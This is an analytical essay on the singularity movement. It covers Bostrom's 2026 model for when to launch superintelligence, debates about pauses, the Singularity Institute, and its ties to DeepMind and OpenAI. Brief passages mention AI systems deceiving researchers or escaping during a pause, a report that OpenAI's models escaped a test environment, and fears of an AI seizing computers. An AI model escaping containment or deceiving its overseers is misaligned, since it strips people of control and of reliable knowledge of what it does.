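A future of a billion years therefore requires the risk to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect this. His simplest model may be too pessimistic, since a civilisation with settlements around many stars would be harder to destroy and each century might be worth more than the last. Singularity activists can also answer that a good superintelligence would end the dangerous period, but they then have to show that it could. Thorstad disputes that a superintelligence will arise from an intelligence explosion. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would stop Good's loop from running away.

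He also has a broader doubt about expected-value calculations in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. In *The Scope of Longtermism* he argues that the foreseeable effects of most actions fade with time, while the unforeseeable ones may be good or bad and tend to cancel out. Few actions would then have predictable effects on the far future large enough to outweigh their effects on the present. He allows exceptions, such as the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. A singularity campaign is harder to justify than an asteroid survey, because astronomers can check whether they have found the asteroids. Donors had the same problem comparing the Singularity Institute with other charities.

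### If only people now alive count

Many people do not think that never being born is a loss to anyone. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die, and the lives that would have followed do not count. Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If nobody then alive would live to see space settlement, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He put that disaster in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but would not always come first.

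The answer changes if a singularity might arrive in time to stop people now alive from ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the probability of this below 1 per cent. These people would then have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they lived long enough. Someone who cares about them has to weigh the risk that they will die of old age against the risk that a hasty singularity will kill them.

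About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If a singularity would end those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, so by this rough calculation a year's delay saves lives on average if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). A ten-year delay for safety research would have to cut the risk by more than about 7 points. Lowering it from 20 to 10 per cent would be enough, but lowering it from 5 to 2.5 per cent would not.

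Each later row of the table below changes one assumption in the first.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A singularity would end all deaths | 0.73 |
| It would prevent only half of them | 0.37 |
| It would give each person saved 10 more years, while extinction costs each victim 40 | 0.18 |
| It would also remove a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 1.23 |
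| Future generations count, and humanity could last a billion years | 0.0000001 |

The answer changes by a factor of about seven depending on the factual assumptions, and by a factor of about seven million depending on the moral one. Two activists who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether to wait.

### The 2026 timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the interests of people now alive and examined them in detail. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He preferred this to the comparison critics of AI companies often make, which is to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life.

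His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

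People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. In his model they should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

and then launch. Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *k* is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent. People who start with a 20 per cent risk wait eight months, and people who start with a 5 per cent risk do not wait at all.

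| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is best only when the risk starts high and research makes steady progress at a moderate pace. When research is very fast, the best wait is short because the work is soon done. When research is very slow, the best wait is often short too, because waiting gains so little.

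He then assumed that people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, and that people dislike gambling with the years they already have. These changes lengthen some waits and shorten others. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, people who start with a 50 per cent risk would wait 8.4 years and launch superintelligence when the chance of it killing everyone is still about one in five.

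Bostrom's model also sets the death rate during the wait too high. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 (2.5 per cent) dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is under 0.8 per cent of the population. Death rates start low and rise as people age. With the actual rate, the threshold in the example falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. Even a rate of 1 per cent, which allows for the ageing of people now alive, gives a wait of more than eight years. His general method still works after this correction, but his advice to launch quickly looks much weaker for middling risks, which are the most disputed.

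### What a pause would buy

The calculations so far assume that a year of delay improves safety by the same proportion whenever it comes. Bostrom thinks a delay would help most just after developers have built a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people, and before they release it widely. Safety researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help with their research. Until it exists, they have to practise on weaker systems without knowing what design the final one will have.

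In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Once AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 per cent for the following year and lower after that. People who start with a 20 per cent risk do best to pause for about nine months once they have AGI. If they could also choose when to reach it, they would do best to reach it immediately and pause for about 16 months. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

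A developer that followed this advice would have to stop just when its system was most valuable and its competitors were close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that a leading company could pause alone only as long as its lead lasted, and he puts current leads at a few months. The strategy also assumes that researchers can study the finished system before it becomes dangerous. If the system could deceive them or escape, the danger would be greatest during the months that Bostrom considers the safest.

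Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse another when one would help. Governments might exempt military projects, and research would move to organisations with less oversight. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

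When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a commenter replied that several of these describe a failed pause, which is a reason to design a better one. This is fair for a pause that lets hardware research continue, since negotiators could include hardware in the agreement. It is less convincing for secret military work, which might go undetected even if an agreement banned it.

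### Replies to the timing paper

Most of Bostrom's critics objected to his choice of whose interests to count. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on the ethics of advanced AI, said in *Full speed ahead!* that he was shocked to see a leading thinker on existential risk leave out future generations. He also objected that Bostrom's paper measures how long and how well people live, while people care about much else. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

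Bostrom argues that people's wishes for their families to live roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren while younger people may want haste for the sake of their parents. But this leaves out the wish that humanity should continue after everyone now living has died. When a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations, the eight-month wait in the table became 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

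Another commenter based an objection on one of Bostrom's own footnotes, which allows readers to treat the risk of extinction as the expected share of people whom the launch will kill. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is then no worse than a certainty of killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it ignores how the years are shared out. This is a sound defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the 97 per cent figure does not establish whether anyone should launch.

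Bostrom also concedes that longer waits would make sense if people could live longer without superintelligence. He calculates that if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Several commenters thought it a better goal to campaign for.

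In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, and that he considered it one part of a more complete view. Critics predicted that readers would overlook this qualification, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

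Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon who believes an operation is in the patient's interest still has to ask for consent. Asking is harder in this case because the patients' interests conflict. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait than people who are young and comfortable. Some people could therefore die during a delay that the majority voted for.

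### Growth against extinction

Longer life is only one of the benefits people expect from AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk they should accept for economic growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year that society uses it. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. He assumes that people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption.

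One more year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. The extra year is worth having as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. This ratio rises as they grow richer, because extra goods add less to an already comfortable life while death would take more away. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

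How long society should run AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, society should run AI for 40 years, which would make it about 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after about four and a half years, when it would be 57 per cent richer and would have run about a 4 per cent risk of extinction. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so they could agree on every fact about AI and still recommend accepting very different risks.

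As Bostrom notes, Jones found that society could accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduced ordinary deaths. People soon have enough goods, but they may value their hundredth healthy year almost as much as their fiftieth. The strongest case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on medicine, and it would be much weaker if less dangerous AI could supply the same treatments.

### Changing the order of inventions

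Campaigners can seek different speeds for different technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He suggested promoting vaccines, sensors and drugs while delaying biological weapons, and deploying defences against nanotechnology before many groups could use it to attack. If it works, this avoids much of the loss from delay, because useful medicine does not have to wait for safety research.

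Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will protect people. Research on how a virus spreads may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Researchers concerned with AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, because they wanted AI to do what people intend. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, whose commercial success intensified the race to build more capable AI. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it has become hard to change.

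Even a technology that reduces danger can backfire. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching AGI against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Suppose a company would refuse to launch at a 30 per cent risk of extinction but would launch at 15 per cent. The company would then launch if a new safety technique halved the risk, and humanity would face a 15 per cent risk that it would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

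Such uncertainty is a reason for caution about which technologies to promote, but it does not show that all of them should advance at the same pace. Governments need only judge better than chance, and some cases are fairly clear, such as equipment that detects new diseases. Governments can also revise their choices as they learn more.

Superintelligence is the hardest technology to classify. In 2002 Bostrom thought that it should come early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them with other threats, including nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had wanted the same order in his plan. By 2014 Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, a book about how such a machine might destroy humanity and how hard it would be to control.

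## The Singularity Summit and the founding of AI companies

Between 2006 and 2012 the Singularity Institute spread its message through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and later through the web forum LessWrong. It wanted money and researchers for its work on making superintelligence safe, and found some of both. The publicity also reached people who wanted to build AI, and some of them founded or financed companies that now lead the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI later credited Yudkowsky, who had been warning against the technology, with speeding up its development.

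### The Summit

The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Admission was free, and Upcoming's event listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), gave the capacity as about 1,800. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The other speakers included Bostrom, Drexler, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and the director of Stanford's AI laboratory. Holding a public meeting contrasted sharply with *The Plan to Singularity*, in which Yudkowsky had hoped that the subject might never become a public question.

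His hope of winning over rich technologists was closer to coming true. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* observed that the Institute had turned from one man's "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group, and that Thiel's patronage would impress other wealthy people. It also called the Institute the main force behind the event. Tyler Emerson, who ran the Institute, wrote in to say that a Stanford academic programme had organised the event. This modest correction also helped the Institute, because a university's name made an odd subject look respectable.

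The conference soon began charging for admission. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the October 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone had paid that price, the Institute would have taken in about $400,000. Most of the income must have gone to costs, since the Institute wrote two years later that the Summit was only "beginning to yield a profit". Thiel had by then donated more than $100,000 to the Institute.

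MIRI's *Singularity Summit* describes a programme of about 25 speakers over two days, on subjects that included robotics, regenerative medicine and links between brains and computers. The danger of superintelligence was one subject among many, and someone could easily have gone home more excited about AI than worried about it. But the Summit did draw in some academics. MIRI counted the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro among the speakers who went on to do important work on the problems it works on.

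In late 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, said in Singularity University's announcement that the meaning of the word "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. He planned to spend the proceeds on technical research, for which he wanted to hire mathematicians, and to rename the Institute to avoid confusion with Singularity University. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

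### LessWrong and the 2011 plan

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and filled it with essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, that he had been writing for another blog since 2006. He explained why in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). Some causes, he wrote, need supporters who reason a little better than usual, and his was an extreme case. After years of slow progress in explaining his cause, he had decided to train people to reason first, expecting that some of them would then see the point of it.

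This is a sensible way to promote a claim that sounds absurd but is true, but it would work almost as well for a false one, because the readers who stay are those who find the author's other conclusions convincing. LessWrong's regular readers took superintelligence seriously, but for this reason that is weak evidence that they were right to.

The site's audience was much larger than the Summit's. In its August 2011 Strategic Plan, the Singularity Institute reported that the site had over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in London, New York, Paris and more than 20 other places. By Yudkowsky's old rule of thumb, 100,000 serious readers would produce 100 to 1,000 real helpers.

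The Institute openly planned to "recruit supporters via LessWrong.com", solve research problems there, and enlarge the community of critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". It called that community a critical source of money and talent.

The first of the plan's four priorities for 2011 and 2012 was "public-facing research on creating a positive singularity". The Institute expected these publications to advance its mission directly and to make it more credible, which would bring in money and collaborators. The other priorities were outreach, the Summit itself and better management, which included written job descriptions and a line of credit to cover the payroll when cash ran short. The plan was much less ambitious than Yudkowsky's first and gave no date for a singularity. An extra $500,000 would pay for two more researchers, a summer programme for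 young mathematicians and some prizes.

To show its influence, the Institute quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written in 2010 that these ideas were "guiding principles" for many leading technologists. Lanier was complaining, in an article that attacked the singularity as a new religion, but he agreed with the Institute that the ideas influenced powerful people in Silicon Valley.

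### Worries about running a cause

Yudkowsky had already warned his readers in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007) that a group can become cultish without a bad leader or a bad idea. He argued that people favour their own group, admire its leaders too much and unite against critics, and that a noble aim does not stop them. He compared this to a house that warms up whenever the air conditioning stops. He therefore thought members should ask how cultish their group is, and where, instead of whether it is a cult.

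One commenter thought a group devoted to rationality would at least be easier to criticise, because it had accepted a standard outsiders could hold it to. Another replied that members could redefine "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods. Yudkowsky's question about degree is a good one, but he offered no way to measure the answer. In 2010 a LessWrong reader scored the site against two published cult checklists and found it a likely cult on both. A second reader used the same lists and decided it probably was not.

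Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* later reported that several people said the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, although Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one. Some readers arrive wanting an authority to trust, and other people can offer to be that authority.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay dealt with rivalry between causes. The incoming president of an organisation had told him that "This is the best thing you can do" worked badly on rich donors, while the X Prize Foundation did very well with "Here is a cool thing you can do." Yudkowsky concluded that campaigners should stop ranking their causes in public, because a claim to be the best is harder to prove and invites comparisons that can spoil people's satisfaction in what they already give. He thought hearing about a second cause might even increase a person's total giving, because people keep separate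 mental accounts for different kinds of spending. He offered no data for this. His advice conflicts with effective altruism's open ranking of causes.

The sharpest criticism came in August 2010, when a mathematics graduate student posting as multifoliaterose argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that donations to the Institute probably made extinction more likely. He reasoned that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and then of the speaker's subject, and others avoid the subject so they won't be associated with it. His example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite killed him, a colleague would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety". Outsiders could not check such a claim even if it were true. He advised donors to withhold their money until the staff agreed to be more careful.

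His evidence, the reactions of fellow students, was anecdotal. He also reported that Carl Shulman, who knew the Institute well, thought it did more good than harm to the subject's reputation. Other readers objected to the remedy. One wrote that people see through hypocrisy and that he trusted Yudkowsky for answering awkward questions directly. Another preferred a few very good allies to many lukewarm ones. A third thought that someone who considers an organisation mad is no worse for its fundraising than someone who has never heard of it, so dividing opinion can raise money.

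These replies are reasonable if the aim is to raise money, since a few large donors can support a small institute, but they are weaker if the aim is to build a research field, which needs the goodwill of ordinary academics. One critic in the same discussion said the trouble was "not just a PR problem". He wrote that the Institute made forecasts by methods with no track record and had too little contact with computer scientists who could have corrected it. People who study epidemics have better public relations because they have to get past peer review and government funders. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, pressed the Institute on similar points two years later.

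In 2014 the student added a note saying that he had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the Institute, and that his concerns were legitimate but less important than he had thought and no longer applied to MIRI.

Both camps in this argument counted supporters, but neither counted readers who accept that superhuman AI is possible, think its dangers are manageable and decide to build it.

### From the Summit to DeepMind

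Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and secured his backing there. Business Insider, citing a *New York Times* report, says the conversation took place at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had heard that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but are worth the same. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

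The introduction and the investment are therefore reasonably well documented, but they do not establish that Yudkowsky's ideas persuaded Thiel to invest. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else wanted to back it, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become expensive and mainstream. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's investment firm.

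The Summit did not give the founders their ambition either. Legg was already writing blog posts about when AGI would arrive. Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year, so he would probably have looked for another way to meet him without the Summit.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of the main donors to research on AI risk, also invested in DeepMind. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He was correcting the occasional claim that he and Thiel were its original funders.

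### From DeepMind to OpenAI

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who worried about AI hardly spoke to AI researchers, a speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls. Many of the researchers felt threatened and feared for their funding, and each group thought the other crazy or reckless. The speaker describes an effort to bring the researchers into the conversation.

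Elon Musk was among those the warnings had reached. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. That December he and Altman launched OpenAI. Digital Journal's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that its backers acted partly from fear that Google, which they did not trust, would end up controlling AI. In an email to Musk that May, which became public in their later lawsuit, Altman had argued that people almost certainly could not prevent AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

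The email is better evidence than anyone's later memories, because Altman wrote it while he was making the decision. It shows that worry about who would control AI helped start the company, but not where that worry came from.

Altman made that link in a tweet on 3 February 2023, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). In his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was still far outside mainstream opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

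Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account of that decision carries weight. He is repeating what others told him about DeepMind, though the record of the Summit partly supports him. His comparison of Yudkowsky with everyone else is hard to believe because it ranks him above the scientists who invented the methods. Altman may also have enjoyed telling Yudkowsky, who had publicly accused the AI companies of endangering the world, that he had helped create them.

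### Whether warning about superintelligence hastened it

To explain why a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, a campaigner has to convince people that someone can build it and that it would be more powerful than any earlier invention. Some listeners will conclude that they should build it themselves.

The warnings also brought investors and founders together, at the Summit for example, and gave ambitious young researchers a reason to choose the field. Rivalry may have mattered most. A person who believes that AI is dangerous and that someone will build it anyway has a reason to start a careful company, but each new company puts pressure on the others to move faster. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more caution founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. By June 2026, according to Stanford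 Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worrying about a race to the bottom.

Sceptics answer that all this would have happened without the Institute. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, using chips Nvidia had designed for video games. Google had started a neural-network group the year before, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of these advances depended on the Summit, and Google had the money and a commercial reason to continue.

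This reply is strong on the technology but weaker on its timing. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis recalled that in 2010 "almost nobody was working in AI" and that people thought it a dead end. He was exaggerating, since universities had thousands of AI researchers, but few investors would then pay for work on general intelligence. OpenAI also took an approach that its richest rival had passed over. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed it as brute force, and around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much could be gained from simply making models larger. Google later had a capable chatbot but kept it from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

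How much the warnings changed the date of AGI depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the Summit DeepMind had a 70 per cent chance of finding similar money at about the same time and a 30 per cent chance of never starting. If the field would be two years behind without DeepMind, the Summit brought AGI forward by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years on average, or about seven months. If other laboratories would have made up all but six months of that gap, the average falls to less than two months. A similar calculation for OpenAI would probably give a larger figure, because a new competitor changes how fast the others move.

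Better evidence could narrow the range. Letters and emails from 2010 might show whether other investors had turned DeepMind down and what Thiel's partners said about its purpose. Researchers could also ask early employees of DeepMind and OpenAI what drew them to the work, and ask the same of people who joined Google's or Facebook's AI groups in the same years. If the warnings had a large influence, the DeepMind and OpenAI employees should mention them much more often. Memories are unreliable after a decade, so applications and messages from the time would be better evidence than interviews.

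On the present evidence, the warnings helped to start OpenAI and gave DeepMind useful contacts and some money. They probably brought AGI closer, but there is little evidence that they did so by many years.

Some defenders of the Institute think it fortunate that the people who came to lead the field had at least heard of the danger, when a trading firm or a less thoughtful technology company might have led it instead. The warnings also attracted funding for safety research that might otherwise have started much later. This defence works only if the leaders' concern changes what they do under competition. If it does, superintelligence could arrive slightly earlier and still be safer.

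### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think people who warn about AI and people who promote it belong to a single movement. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space, and longtermism is the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority. Globaia's outline of TESCREAL lists both the Singularity Institute and the Summit under singularitarianism.

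In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres traced these ideas to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters also hoped to produce a superior kind of human. They argued that the pursuit of AGI continues this project. In their view, people who promise that AGI will bring utopia and people who fear it will bring extinction both tell the public that a godlike machine is coming and that a small group of experts must handle it. They said this message draws money and political attention to AI companies and away from people whom AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers and victims of biased systems. They also objected that engineers test a product against its intended use, and a machine meant to do everything has no defined use to test.

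Their history is largely right about these institutions. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shared a stage, Thiel funded the Summit and also invested in DeepMind, and Altman credits someone who warned about AI with helping to found OpenAI. The industry can also profit from alarm. In July 2026, Altman announced that the singularity had arrived, days after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. *What Is the Singularity and Why Does Sam Altman Say We Are* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described a fierce online argument over whether his announcement was a warning or hype, though such a remark can be both.

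The first reply is that people with a shared origin can have different aims. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh wrote in 2023 that the label works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. Some people in the bundle demand the fastest possible development, while MIRI wants a halt. A company may gain prestige from the claim that its product could end the world, but it would lose its business if governments acted on MIRI's advice. Even where the link to eugenics is accurate, it cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, which depends on how such machines would behave. Some leading AI scientists with no roots in the movement, including Yoshua Bengio, have also come to fear that danger.

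Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim about distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in 2025. Participants who read news about AI as a threat to human survival became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. This is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one of these things at a time. The experiments did not cover how donors and legislators, the people the Institute most wanted to reach, divide their limited money and time.

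Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up the goal of AGI and build systems with a defined purpose. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) describes plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies and win over progressives in the US Congress. Torres and MIRI both call the AI race out of control, so the critics and some of the people they criticise now want lawmakers to restrain the same companies.

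## GiveWell's assessment of the Singularity Institute

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good with each extra dollar. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007, and its best-known recommendations are cheap health programmes in poor countries. Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why he would not recommend it. He thought the Institute's work would most likely make no difference, and that if it did, it would increase the risk of human extinction. By 2016 he was helping to run a grant-maker that gave the Institute money.

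### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the Institute, gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit. *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (Wood, 2009) summarises the first, in which she compared intelligence to a lever, because a smarter agent can find more ways to achieve its goals. The New Atlantis covered the last, "How much it matters to know what matters", in which Salamon complained that people act out of habit or to fill a social role when a little calculation would serve them better. She said that some people spend four years in medical school without first comparing salaries. The magazine's sceptical reporter wondered whether Salamon spoke at conferences because it maximised her income.

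She then made her own estimate that $100 of funding for work on AI risk would save about 800 lives on average, or eight per dollar, and that half a day of work would save about as many. She told the audience not to trust the result too much because she had simplified a lot and guessed some of the figures.

The table below shows how such an estimate works. The population and the Institute's 2009 budget are real, but the two percentages are invented so that the result matches Salamon's answer.

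| Step | Figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| People alive in 2009 | 6.8 billion | 6.8 billion lives at stake |
| Chance that superhuman AI kills everyone | 10% | 680 million expected deaths |
| Share of that risk removed by a year of the Institute's work | 0.64% | 4.35 million expected lives saved |
| Cost of the year's work | $541,080 | About 8 lives per dollar |

The result depends most on the third line, the tractability figure. A sceptic might put the risk at 1 per cent and a pessimist at 50, which changes the answer by a factor of 50, but the true share of the risk removed could be a million times smaller than the figure used, or negative.

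Supporters could reply that the Institute would compare well with other charities even if the estimate were much too high. The charity that GiveWell rated highest a few years later gave out mosquito nets and saved a life for just under $2,300, according to *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument*. At eight lives per dollar, the Institute would do about 18,000 times as much good. It would do as much good per dollar as the nets even if a year of its work removed only one part in three million of the risk. If future generations counted too, as in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, the necessary share would be far smaller.

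The same arithmetic is less reassuring if the Institute's work might do harm, because the right choice can then depend on finer judgements than anyone can make about a research institute. Suppose the Institute would either cut the risk by 0.64 per cent or raise it by the same amount. A donor who was 50.003 per cent sure that it would help should then prefer it to the nets, while one who was 49.997 per cent sure should pay it to stop.

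Writers on LessWrong had already prepared its readers for this way of thinking about charity. In 2009 Yudkowsky advised them to buy good feelings and real benefits for others separately, because a gift that tries to provide both usually does badly at one. In 2010 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compared a donor to an Arctic explorer with a limited budget, who can afford to pack only what will best keep him alive. Yudkowsky thought his cause needed readers like these. He joked that AI research could not compete with treating rare diseases in cute kittens until people understood ideas such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about 2,000 victims as about 200,000.

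Not all of these readers accepted Salamon's figure. In 2011 the Institute ran an appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), in which donors offered to match gifts up to that total. One reader said he would give his money to the Institute if the estimate of eight lives per dollar was true. Another thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

### The Google Maps AGI

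GiveWell (2010) had already told its readers that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But it did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff that February and asked what they were doing, they mentioned a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet and nutrition. The staff could argue that this would teach people to reason better, but it had no obvious bearing on superintelligence.

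That May, Karnofsky discussed the Institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who supported it, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email for six weeks and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn estimated a double-digit percentage chance that people would die in an AI disaster and at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within two decades. He compared himself to a terminally ill patient who looks for a cure even if the research might be premature. Karnofsky likened the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the computer was invented.

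Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were vague enough that perhaps neither would apply to what happened.

Karnofsky's main proposal was an AGI that worked like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but does not drive the car. His AGI would similarly accept a goal, predict the outcome of each possible action, score each outcome and report the best plan. Since the program would only calculate and report, he saw no reason to fear that it would seize computers or rewrite itself.

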